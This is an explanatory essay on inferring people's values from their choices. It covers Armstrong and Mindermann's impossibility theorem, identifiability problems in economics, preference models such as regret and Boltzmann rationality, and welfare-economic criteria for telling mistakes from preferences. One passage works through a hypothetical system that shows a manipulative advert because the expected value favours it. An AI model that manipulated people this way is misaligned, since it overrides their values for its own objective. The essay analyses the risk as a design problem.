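Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. Such pairs exist for any policy, and constructing them takes no knowledge of psychology. The fully rational pair assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, so she never makes a mistake. Under the anti-rational pair, everything she does is a mistake. If both foods were available, an assistant that believed the first row would pass her the crisps, and one that believed the second would pass her the fruit.

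Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. For instance, doubling every reward leaves the person's preferences in the same order. Other ambiguity goes away if the learner watches an optimal agent in enough different environments. When the planner is unknown, the ambiguity is not harmless, and watching the person in more environments does not remove it, because each new environment only adds states to the policy and the same constructions cover those states too.

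A wrong guess can cause a loss close to the maximum. Suppose an assistant has to choose one of two snacks for someone, and knows only that one is worth 1 to them and the other −1. If it picks either, it may lose 2, the largest possible loss. If it tosses a coin, its expected loss, or regret, is 1 whichever snack is better. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that no policy can guarantee a better result in general, because for every policy there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

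### A preference for simple explanations

Countless bizarre theories fit any set of data, and scientists choose among them by giving simpler theories more weight. It seems that Occam's razor should therefore rule out a planner that flips the sign of someone's values.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that favoring simpler pairs doesn't remove the degenerate ones. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. Suppose the program for the simplest compatible pair is a million bits long. Running that pair's planner on its reward function gives the policy, so the policy has a program that is barely longer. A few extra lines turn this program into one for the fully rational pair. They define a reward function that checks whether an action matches the policy, and a planner that loops over the actions and takes the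 one with the highest immediate reward. The total is a million bits plus a small constant, $c$. The same goes for the anti-rational and indifferent pairs, so all three are within $c$ bits of the simplest compatible pair.

Similarly, if we negate the reward function in any planner-reward pair and have the planner negate it again, the behaviour stays the same. So for any reasonable account of someone's values, there is another of about the same complexity in which all their values are reversed.

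These results depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, one that can express the steps above (looping over actions, applying a planner, adding a minus sign) in short programs. They acknowledge that the results are false in some languages. For example, a language could use the single character "0" for the correct account of human values and take pages to express any other account, but its designer would already need to know the correct account. For any two languages, the complexities differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

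The argument has a bigger gap, which concerns the size of $c$. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so an explanation 10 bits longer is about 1,000 times less likely. An explanation within $c$ bits of the simplest one can therefore still be much less probable than it. Suppose the shortest way to generate someone's behaviour is to write down their values and biases and run the two together. The fully rational pair would have to contain that whole program plus the extra lines, so the reasonable pair would be shorter and could be much more probable. This seems quite likely for a simulated agent, whose programmer wrote the values and biases down separately.

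To rule this out for people, Armstrong and Mindermann also need any reasonable pair to be much more complex than the policy alone. They conjecture that it is and give informal arguments. One is that a full account of someone's biases contains an enormous amount of detail. In an experiment on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A reasonable planner has to include how large this effect is, why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and who is most susceptible.

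That argument isn't enough by itself, since the policy also contains those details. A complete argument has to show that dividing behaviour into values and biases takes information that the policy lacks. As evidence, the paper cites disagreement among people about how to make this division. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about risky choice, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values. If a decomposition depends on who makes it and when, it has to include facts about that person as well as about the person being described. The last argument, that thousands of years of thinking about rationality have failed to produce a simple recipe, is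 weaker, as the paper more or less acknowledges.

The central question is whether the distinction between values and biases is part of the process that produces behaviour or a judgement people make about the behaviour afterwards. If it is part of the process, a short description of that process might reveal it. People disagree about the distinction, which favours the second view, but they can also disagree about things that have a definite answer.

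Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help much. One could count running time as well as length, since the fully rational pair looks slow if it has to run the policy ten times to check ten possible actions. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that this fails. The indifferent pair runs the policy only once, and a planner that can read the reward function's source code can find the policy inside it and run that directly. Penalising only complex planners, or only complex rewards, also fails because each degenerate pair has one part that is almost empty. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow a mixed pair that treats the person as indifferent in half of the states and fully rational in the rest.

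### The same problem in economics

Economists have a similar result that doesn't involve irrationality. It concerns *dynamic discrete choice* models, which describe choices made in sequence and attribute apparent noise to considerations that the observer cannot see. The observer wants to recover people's rewards, their discount factor, and their beliefs about what each action leads to. With 10 states and 2 actions, Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns, while the policy supplies only 10 numbers. Most of the unknowns are beliefs, and economists often remove these unknowns by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. But John Rust showed in 1994 that even under that assumption, choices don't determine the discount factor.

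Rawat and Rust give a reward function that fits any behaviour:

$$r(s,a)=\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

To see why it works, write $\gamma$ for the discount factor and $V(s)$ for the value of being in state $s$, and set the rationality constant to 1. The model then requires

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

where $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the person's belief that action $a$ leads to state $s'$. Try $V=0$ in every state. The first equation becomes $Q(s,a)=\log\pi(a \mid s)$, and the second gives $V(s)=\log\sum_a\pi(a \mid s)=\log 1=0$, as required. Choosing actions in proportion to $e^{Q}$ then reproduces $\pi$ exactly. The discount factor and the beliefs dropped out of the calculation, so this one reward function fits whatever they are. It is the economists' counterpart of the fully rational pair, with a reward that simply restates what the person tends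 to do. Unlike the true reward, it mixes what she gets from an action now with what she expects to follow.

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that to infer utilities from choices, an analyst must assume a discount factor, a distribution for the unseen considerations, and the present and future utility of one reference option. Under each set of assumptions, exactly one set of utilities for the other options fits the observed choices perfectly. They also note, crediting Charles Manski, that any model of a forward-looking person makes the same predictions as some model of a person who never thinks ahead.

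Suppose a woman goes to the gym in 73% of weeks. Staying at home is worth 0 to her, and each visit gives her a health benefit worth 4 units the following week. If the visit itself is worth $u$ and her discount factor is $\gamma$, the log odds of her going are $u+4\gamma$, which must equal about 1 to give a rate of 73%. With a discount factor of 0.9, $u$ is −2.6, so she dislikes the gym and goes for the sake of her health. With a discount factor of 0, $u$ is +1, so she enjoys the gym and gives the later health benefit no weight. With a discount factor of 0.25, $u$ is 0, so she is indifferent to the visit itself. If a pill gave the same health benefit, only the woman who dislikes the gym would be glad to stop going.

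According to Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, researchers usually fix the discount factor at some plausible value, such as 0.95, often with little economic justification. Here, that would give a dislike of 2.8 units, a figure that owes as much to the convention as to the woman. Nor could her choices show that the convention was wrong. Abbring and Daljord point out that without further restrictions, no data on choices and states can falsify these models. (Restrictions on utility can narrow down the discount factor, at a price.)

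The gym example doesn't show whether a low discount factor is a bias or just reflects how much she cares about next week. Models of present bias are meant to separate the two by applying a penalty to everything after today, on top of ordinary discounting. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that some otherwise useful restrictions identify only the product of the present-bias factor and the discount factor. If the weight she puts on next week is 0.72, her present-bias factor could be 0.8 and her discount factor 0.9, or the reverse. An analyst who counts present bias as a mistake and ordinary discounting as a preference would advise her differently in each case.

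### Possible ways out

People infer each other's values all the time, and they often agree. If a friend says she wants to quit smoking and then lights a cigarette, few of us conclude that she was lying or that she wants to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this observation and reconcile it with the theorem. The theorem applies to human observers too, so besides preferring simple explanations, these observers must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. A machine that had these *normative assumptions* could make the same inferences.

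If this reply is right, values can still be inferred, provided the learner gets its assumptions from somewhere other than the choices it is interpreting. It could get them from people's judgements about each other, like the survey answers that Evans and colleagues used to check their model of the donut-lover. The learner would then inherit any errors in those judgements, and would have to decide whose to use when they conflict. Our everyday success at inferring values is also weaker evidence than it seems. When I give a friend fruit and she thanks me, her thanks are one more action that every row of the table could be extended to predict. I take them as confirmation that she likes fruit because I already assume that people usually thank others for things they like.

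Another suggestion is to use evidence other than choices. Asking people what they want doesn't get around the theorem, because what a person would say is already in the lookup table. Evidence about how they reach their decisions might help, since different algorithms can produce the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and will lose only if he holds the last two tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, perhaps because she wants the money and is relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his betting that he has the tens. These two explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions.

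Someone who could read Alice's program might settle the question. It might show that she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, or that she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. The theorem therefore limits only what we can infer from behaviour. But reading the program works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and brains have no such labels. A learner with a complete brain scan would still need a theory of which brain states are values, which the scan wouldn't supply. Watching Alice play other hands, such as one where she has seen Bob's cards, would satisfy most of us in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but say that we would be relying on a great many normative assumptions to draw that conclusion.

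Psychological realism alone doesn't determine which class of planners to use, because the temptation and self-image models of the crisps example are both realistic but disagree about which food she prefers. This limits the most practical response, which is to say that nobody is anti-rational and that psychologists know enough about real planners to consider only a small class of them.

Some researchers hope to derive the class from a general principle. On one such view, apparent biases are the best use of limited brainpower in the environments our ancestors lived in. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this approach is extremely hard in practice and wrongly assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Christiano similarly thinks that if there is a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising, the best single guess is something like reproductive success, which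 isn't what anyone wants an assistant to pursue on their behalf.

Restricting the class works in some settings. Christiano accepts that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains where people act more or less rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. Armstrong and Mindermann are hopeful that a few minimal assumptions about planners and rewards would let a learner infer the rest from data. Their theorem allows this, because it rules out only inference without such assumptions. Choosing the assumptions means deciding which influences on a choice count as mistakes, which welfare economists have studied in detail.

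### What a perfect predictor would add

A predictor that made no errors would be equivalent to the policy itself. It could replace years of observation, and a learner could query it about situations nobody has ever been in. But perfecting a model like Centaur would only give the learner the entire policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already assumes the learner has.

Christiano expects ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour. But a system that acts on a perfectly accurate model of a person does exactly what that person would have done, mistakes included. To do better on the person's behalf, it needs an error model, which specifies which parts of their behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair", and he suspects that it is at least as hard to write down as a complete model of behaviour. Standard machine learning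 can't produce it, because training needs some measure of success, and predictive accuracy doesn't distinguish the good part of a decision from the bad.

Suppose a model perfectly predicts what people will buy after seeing a manipulative advert. They may be buying rationally because the product is worth more to them once they have seen the advert, or the advert may have overridden their values without changing them. Both explanations lead to the same predictions, but only the first implies that showing people the advert and selling them the product benefits them.

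Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system may have a reason to manipulate even if it gives the first explanation a low probability. Suppose that probability is 5%. If the system does nothing, a customer gets 0.5 units of value under either explanation. The system can instead show an advert that creates a craving so easy to satisfy that she would get 1 unit if the craving were a real value, and 0.48 if it were not. The expected value of showing the advert is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.48, or 0.506. This is more than 0.5, so the system shows the advert, even if its predictions about her are flawless.

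A learner with the complete lookup table could look up what someone would choose when tired, after a week of reflection, or after an hour of adverts, and what they would later say about each choice. It would still have to decide which of those entries to treat as evidence of their values.

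## What simpler models make identifiable, and at what price

Inferring values from choices requires assumptions that the data don't supply, and a simple observation model supplies some of them. Boltzmann rationality, for instance, leaves only the constant $\beta$ open, so a learner who adopts it excludes the possibility that people pursue the opposite of what they value. A black-box predictor includes no such assumption. A definite answer about values may justify a simple model's worse predictions, depending on how much of that answer the data determine and how it would change if the model is false.

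### What Boltzmann choices reveal

For a single choice between options $a$ and $b$, Boltzmann rationality implies

$$\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}=\beta\,[U(a)-U(b)]$$

Unlimited data would determine the choice probabilities but not fully determine the utilities. Adding a constant to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged, as Pukdee and colleagues note for the Bradley–Terry model, and so does doubling every utility and halving $\beta$. The order of the options also stays the same, so this rarely matters when the learner is helping one person, but it does matter when the learner has to compare people. If Ann picks fruit over crisps 73% of the time and Ben does so 95% of the time, Ben may care three times as much about the difference, or he may be three times as consistent.

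In sequences of choices, the action value $Q(s,a)$ takes the place of $U$. Choices made in a state reveal the gaps between the values of the actions available there, again multiplied by $\beta$. They don't reveal whether one state is better than another. Even a learner that knows the discount factor $\gamma$ and the person's beliefs can add any number it likes to all the action values in a state, as long as it adjusts the rewards to match. The adjusted rewards have the form

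$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\Phi$, the *potential*, assigns a number to every state. This adjustment is called *potential shaping*. It pays a bonus for entering a state and takes the bonus back on leaving. If the potential is zero wherever the task ends, the bonuses cancel along every route, apart from a term for the starting state that all routes share.

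Suppose a woman can take the bus to work or walk to the park. From the park she can follow the river path to work or stop at a café, and either choice ends the trip. Her discount factor is 0.5 per step, and $\beta=1$. The shaped rewards below use a potential of 10 at the park and 0 everywhere else.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home: take the bus | 0 | 0 |
| Home: walk to the park | −1 | 4 |
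| Park: follow the river path | 4 | −6 |
| Park: stop at the café | 3 | −7 |

If she expects to make the best choice at the park, walking is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1 under the original rewards and 4 + 0.5 × (−6) = 1 under the shaped ones. The bus is worth 0 under both, so she walks 73% of the time in either case. At the park, the river path is worth one unit more than the café in both columns. Yet under the original rewards she puts up with the first leg to reach the river, while under the shaped rewards she enjoys the first leg and dislikes everything after it.

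An assistant choosing among her existing routes could use either column. But it would make mistakes if it treated the numbers as a record of what she enjoys. Suppose it can offer her a lift to the park, and it treats the ride itself as neutral, with a reward of 0. Under the original rewards, the lift is worth 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is better than walking. Under the shaped rewards, it is worth −3, so the assistant would not offer it.

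The reward function $\log\pi(a \mid s)$, which fits any behaviour, belongs to this family. In the economists' version of the model, it equals the true reward shaped with $\Phi=V$, where $V$ is the true value of each state and the next state's value is averaged over the states the action may lead to.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how ambiguous the reward is under several standard models, including Boltzmann rationality and perfect optimality. If the woman above were perfectly optimal, she would walk every day, which would show that walking is better than the bus but not by how much. Under Boltzmann rationality, the learner infers the size of the gap from how often she makes mistakes, so its estimate depends heavily on the assumption that people make mistakes in exactly the way the model describes.

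### Risk aversion in the logit model

Having few parameters is no guarantee that choices will determine them. Economists often describe a person's attitude to risk with a single number, $\omega$. Under *constant relative risk aversion*, an amount of money $m$ has utility

$$u_\omega(m)=\frac{m^{1-\omega}}{1-\omega}$$

Utility is $\log m$ when $\omega=1$, and higher values of $\omega$ mean more aversion to risk. The standard logit model puts the expected utilities of two lotteries into the Boltzmann formula.

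Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, show that this combination can behave absurdly. One of their examples is a gamble that pays \$60 with a probability of 10% and \$1 otherwise, against \$5 for certain. People with $\omega$ below about 0.19 prefer the gamble, and everyone else prefers the \$5. One would expect the chance of taking the gamble to fall steadily as $\omega$ rises. With $\beta=1$, the model implies the following:

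| Risk aversion $\omega$ | Utility of gamble minus utility of \$5 | Chance of taking the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 87% |
| 0.4 | −0.93 | 28% |
| 0.75 | −1.27 | 22% |
| 1.5 | −0.93 | 28% |
| 3 | −0.43 | 39% |

Above $\omega=0.75$, more risk-averse people take the gamble more often, because a higher $\omega$ compresses the utility scale while the noise stays the same size. At $\omega=0$, \$5 is worth 4 units more than \$1, but at $\omega=3$ it is worth only 0.48 more, so an extremely cautious person looks almost indifferent.

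Someone who takes the gamble 28% of the time could therefore have a risk aversion of 0.4 or 1.5. At 0.4, they would give up the gamble for anything over \$3.35, while at 1.5 they would give it up for anything over \$1.21. No value of $\omega$ at this level of noise fits someone who takes the gamble only 10% of the time, and the best-fitting estimate stays at 0.75 however cautious they are.

Asking more questions can help tell the two people apart. When an extra question offers \$3 for certain, the model predicts that the first person takes the gamble 56% of the time and the second 34%. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) accepts the criticism of the logit model but argues that critics may have demanded too much monotonicity.

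Still, the problem affects estimates from real experiments. Apesteguia and Ballester reanalysed the choices of 253 people and got an average risk aversion of 0.66 from the logit model. They got 0.75 from a *random parameter model*, in which a person's risk aversion fluctuates and they always take whichever option is best for its current value. The chance of taking the gamble above is then the chance that the current value is below 0.19, which always falls as the person's typical risk aversion rises. Among the most risk-averse participants, the two estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. For impatience they were almost the same, 0.27 and 0.26. The logit model has a similar flaw for impatience, but it shows up only when payoffs are much further in the future than they usually are in experiments.

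Apesteguia and Ballester conclude that the logit model underestimates risk aversion. This is true if the noise affects people's risk aversion and not their evaluation of each lottery, but nobody knows the participants' true values. The two models are about equally simple, with one parameter for preference and one for noise, but changing a seemingly technical assumption about noise moved the estimate for the most cautious people by almost 30%.

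### Summed reward or regret

Fit is easier to weigh against identifiability when the experimenters know what people value. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) taught people the rewards of a task, then asked them to compare *segments*, short stretches of behaviour by a delivery van on a grid.

The usual model of such comparisons uses *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within each segment. People favour the segment with the larger sum, with Boltzmann noise. Knox and colleagues proposed replacing the sum with *regret*, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a segment $\sigma$ is

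$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\left[\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best total reward available from state $s$. The log odds of preferring one segment to another are the second segment's regret minus the first's.

Suppose the van loses 1 unit per step and is five steps from its destination. In one segment it drives two steps closer, and in another two steps further away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The regret of driving closer is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and that of driving away is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of answers will favour driving closer.

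Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons of all possible segments would yield a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. They don't require recovering the true reward itself. In the van example, potential shaping changes the reward but leaves every regret unchanged. They prove that the regret model is identifiable using the fact that a segment has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal. The segments that no other segment beats are therefore exactly the optimal ones, and together they give the best actions in every state.

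Partial return fails this test in several settings. In one, a safe action is worth 0, and a risky action wins some amount or loses 10 with equal chances. If people answer without noise, they prefer winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, whatever the size of the win. Their answers are therefore the same whether the win is 11, which makes the risk worth taking, or 9, which doesn't. Noise would help here, because how often people gave each answer would then depend on the amounts.

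Tasks that can end early cause a different failure. Adding 2 units to the reward for every step raises the partial return of two equally long segments by the same amount, so it doesn't affect people's answers. But a van that lost 1 unit per step now gains 1, so it maximizes its reward by never arriving. Segments with only one step also leave the discount factor undetermined. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known applications, which fine-tune language models on human preferences, have used one-step segments.

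In the human experiment, the van gained \$50 at its destination, lost \$50 if it hit a sheep, and lost \$1 or \$2 per step depending on the road surface. Driving over a coin added \$1, and hitting a roadblock cost another \$1. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, Knox and colleagues had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They calculated each model's predictions from the true rewards and fitted only a scale factor. This comes unusually close to measuring value-conditional accuracy, as long as the participants adopted the goals they were taught. The log loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for giving each option a 50% chance.

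They then inferred rewards from the comparisons and checked how well a van would do if it planned with those rewards. In batches of roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, and regret was usually slightly ahead. These results include a second round of comparisons that Knox and colleagues collected solely to improve the partial return model's performance. Without that round, the van using the partial return model's rewards did worse than one driving at random.

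In this case, the more complicated regret model is better on both fit and identifiability. Partial return is easier to compute, but it predicts worse and isn't generally identifiable, so its worse predictions can't be justified as a way to gain identifiability. It is partly luck that fit and identifiability favour the same model, because the proof shows what a learner could recover from people who judge by regret, whether or not anyone does. The regret model also assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour, which is less likely in a domain they don't know well.

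### Learning the biases from data

If any fixed model of human error is bound to be wrong, an algorithm might be able to learn the errors instead. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a neural network as the planner. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Training can either adjust the network to fit the observed behaviour or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

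Adjusting both with no further assumptions would run into Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. That still allows a demonstrator who minimises the negative of the true reward, so they needed a second assumption, and tried two versions of it:

- The learner knows the rewards for some tasks. The network learned how the demonstrator plans from 7,000 maps with known rewards, and the learner then inferred the rewards on 1,000 others.
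- The demonstrator is close to optimal. The network first learned to imitate a simulated optimal agent, and training then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

The demonstrators, also simulated, moved around 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator was optimal, and the others were short-sighted, open to temptation (with or without foreseeing it), or wrong about the risk of slipping. Each also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning with the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the resulting plan earned.

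Averaged over the twelve demonstrators, the method with known rewards scored 90% and the one that assumed near-optimality scored 86%. The same kind of network scored 80% when trained assuming Boltzmann rationality and 67% when trained assuming perfect optimality. Learning the biases therefore helped, but neural networks only approximate planning. When the demonstrator was optimal, replacing the network with an exact planning algorithm raised the score from about 87% to 98%.

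Shah and colleagues describe the benefit of learning biases as "dwarfed" by this loss. That seems too strong, because the exact planner, which assumed an optimal demonstrator, averaged only 72% over all twelve. They are more convincing about the limits of their first assumption, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

Their appendix has a result that bears more directly on the choice of model. They also measured how often each method predicted the demonstrator's moves on new maps, where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved. For the optimal demonstrator, the results were:

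| Method | Moves predicted | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and rewards learned together, no second assumption | 72% | 3% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting from optimality | 64% | 89% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 62% | 87% |
| Network trained to be optimal | 61% | 87% |
| Exact optimal planner | 26% | 98% |

The worst predictor was the best at inferring rewards, while the best predictor was almost useless for it. The top row also earned the same 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that its inferred rewards contained little or no information about what the demonstrator wanted. The bottom row is harder to interpret because several moves are often equally good, and a method gets no credit for picking a different one from the demonstrator. That may largely explain why its accuracy was only 26%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing among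 five moves. A benchmark that scored probabilities might have given the exact planner a better result, but it probably would not have exposed the fault in the top row, where the predictions were good.

### Estimating preferences and errors together

A less flexible approach gives each kind of error its own parameter and estimates these parameters together with the preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does this for three language models playing short games about sharing and conserving resources. The preference parameters are weights on the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. The error parameters cover noise, discounting, failure to plan ahead, a tendency to repeat the last action, and random lapses.

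Abels and colleagues had to fix the overall scale of the weights, because otherwise a player with strong preferences and a lot of noise would look the same as one with weak preferences and little noise. Different combinations of the remaining parameters can still explain the same behavior. For example, a player may contribute little to a common fund because it doesn't care about its partner, or because it cares but ignores later benefits.

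Suppose, for example, that contributing costs the player 2 units now, gives their partner 2, and leads the partner to return 2 in the next round. If $a$ is the weight on the partner's payoff and $\delta$ is the discount factor, the log odds of contributing are $-2+2a+2\delta$. A player who contributes 27% of the time has log odds of −1, so $a+\delta=0.5$. The player could be generous and short-sighted ($a=0.5$, $\delta=0$), selfish and more patient ($a=0$, $\delta=0.5$), or anything in between.

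More rounds like this would only make the estimate of the sum $a + \delta$ more precise. The prior determines how the learner divides that sum between $a$ and $\delta$. With a uniform prior over values of $a$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the average estimate of $a$ is 0.25. Abels and colleagues use a prior that favours patience, with a density proportional to $\delta^3$. In this example, that prior lowers the estimate of $a$ to 0.10 with the same data.

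The last round can separate the explanations because there is no future to discount, so the generous player would contribute 27% of the time and the selfish one 12%. Abels and colleagues varied the length of the games from one to five rounds, along with the stakes and the partner's strategy. They had also given the language models instructions on what to value, so they could compare the estimated weights with the instructed ones. The correlations were between 0.87 and 0.92 across the three games.

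The agreement varied between games. When the language models were instructed to care only about the environment, their estimated weight on it averaged 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another, although the instruction implied a weight of 1 in both. The models may have followed the instruction less closely in the second game, or the method may have inferred the wrong weight from their choices. Predictive accuracy can't show which happened. Joint estimation predicted held-out choices better than fixing the weights at their instructed values and estimating only the errors, but this would be expected in either case, because free weights can absorb errors that the model leaves out. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation doesn't establish a unique separation between preferences and decision-making.

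### Is a worse predictor worth having?

The case for a simple model that predicts badly is that its parameters at least have definite values, but estimates of those values can be precise and still badly wrong. When the demonstrator in Shah and colleagues' experiment was optimal apart from Boltzmann noise, the exact planner that assumed no noise earned 8.7% of the available reward, with a margin of 0.1 percentage points over ten runs. Presumably it treated random moves as deliberate. The network that assumed Boltzmann rationality earned 91% on the same demonstrator, so the failure came from a false assumption about noise and not from a shortage of data.

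Simple models can still work well when some of their assumptions are wrong. The exact planner also assumed that demonstrators never give in to temptation. It earned 96% from a noiseless demonstrator who did, while the network trained to plan on known rewards earned 91%. The exact planner's wrong assumption seems to have mattered less than the network's approximations. Which wrong assumptions are harmless depends on the task, though, and a proof of identifiability can't show which ones are, because it assumes the model is true.

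A model that predicts worse can therefore be the better choice if it makes values identifiable and its account of how values produce choices is close enough to the truth. Predictive fit offers some evidence about the second condition. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the network that assumed optimality and the network that assumed Boltzmann rationality differed only in the kind of agent they had learned to imitate. For all six noiseless demonstrators, and for the noisy versions of the optimal agent and the two agents open to temptation, the network that predicted more moves also earned more reward, though the predictive gap was at most four percentage points. Predictive fit became misleading when the comparison included a planner that was free to change its account of how values lead to actions.

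## How welfare economists tell mistakes from preferences

Economists have traditionally used people's choices to judge what is good for them. If someone takes soup when she could have had salad, they infer that soup is better for her. This works only if her choices are consistent. If a canteen lists soup first on Mondays and salad first on Tuesdays, and she always takes whatever is listed first, this method implies that soup is both better and worse for her than salad.

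To get further, the canteen needs a *normative assumption*, a premise about which choices, or which influences on choices, count as mistakes. "Menu order shouldn't affect what she eats" is one. Most people would accept it, but it isn't a finding about her behaviour, so someone could reject it without disputing any record of what she ate. The canteen also can't use it to determine which of her two choices to trust. Welfare economists have developed several methods for this, which differ mainly in how much they assume and where they introduce the assumption.

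### Using only the choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep choice as the standard of welfare but rely only on the part of it that is consistent. They describe a choice situation as a pair $(X,d)$, where $X$ is the set of options and $d$ is an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that a policymaker treats as irrelevant to how good the options are. Menu order and the time of choosing are examples. Their criterion is

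$$x\,P^*\,y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad y\notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every } (X,d)\in G \text{ in which both } x \text{ and } y \text{ are available}$$

where $C(X,d)$ is what the person would choose and $G$ is the set of situations from which the analyst takes guidance. In words, $x$ is better than $y$ if she never chooses $y$ when she could have $x$.

One of their examples, with dishes in place of letters, involves four menus:

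| Menu | Her choice |
|---|---|
| Soup, salad | Soup |
| Salad, pasta | Salad |
| Soup, pasta | Pasta |
| Soup, salad, pasta | Soup |

No single ranking of the dishes fits these choices, because her choices from the three pairs form a circle. But she never takes salad when soup is available, so soup is better than salad. She never takes pasta when salad is available, so salad is better than pasta. Soup and pasta can't be ranked against each other, since she takes pasta when offered only those two and soup from the full menu. A caterer choosing among all three should serve her soup, because soup is better than salad and salad is better than pasta, while nothing is better than soup. If the kitchen has only soup and pasta, the caterer can serve either.

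Bernheim and Rangel prove that these verdicts can never form a circle, however erratic the person is. If some did, she could be offered every dish in the circle at once. She would have to take one, but each is a dish she never takes when the one before it is available. The proof needs her choice from the full menu. If the caterer saw only her choices from the three pairs, he would find soup better than salad, salad better than pasta and pasta better than soup. Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to fill such a gap with a reliable model of behaviour, and a good black-box predictor could do this.

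Under this criterion, whatever a person would choose from a menu, in any situation the analyst counts, is among the best options on that menu. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other criterion with this property can settle more comparisons. But it often can't rank the options when choices conflict, as with the woman who eats crisps when they are in front of her and orders fruit a day ahead. Some would trust the advance order because it is made away from temptation, while others would trust the later choice on the grounds that people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choice patterns alone can't resolve this disagreement.

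They argue against removing the conflict by treating "crisps chosen on the spot" and "crisps ordered ahead" as different goods. This would make her choices useless to a policymaker deciding for her, who would be offering a third good, "crisps chosen by the policymaker", which she has never been able to choose. They suggest that a condition can be part of the option if it stays the same when someone else makes the decision, as the colour of a car does, but is ancillary if it concerns the act of choosing.

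The word "never" makes the criterion hard to apply to real data. Under Boltzmann rationality every option has some chance of being picked, so the criterion, taken literally, would not rank any options. Bernheim and Rangel prove that it approaches the ordinary standard as departures from rationality shrink, but their result covers only people who always choose something close to the best option, not someone who occasionally picks a terrible one. A learner with noisy data would need a further assumption about how rare a choice must be before it can be ignored.

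### How much the criterion leaves open

A cautious criterion might be too vague to use. Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, tested whether this happens on standard laboratory and field datasets. They use "predictive power" to mean how little ambiguity a criterion leaves about what someone should select from each set of options, not how accurately a model forecasts choices. In the lunch example, the criterion leaves one dish on three of the menus and two on the fourth, an average of 1.25, so its predictive power is fairly high.

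Bouacida and Martin found that Bernheim and Rangel's criterion and a similar one, the transitive core, typically have high predictive power. An earlier version of *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* reported that this isn't automatic. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion gave no clear guidance for most of the hypothetical patterns of demand in the study, but it did for most of the patterns people actually showed. Bouacida and Martin also found that predictive power was closely related to the number of direct cycles, in which someone chooses $x$ over $y$ on one occasion and $y$ over $x$ on another. That makes sense, because each direct cycle removes a comparison.

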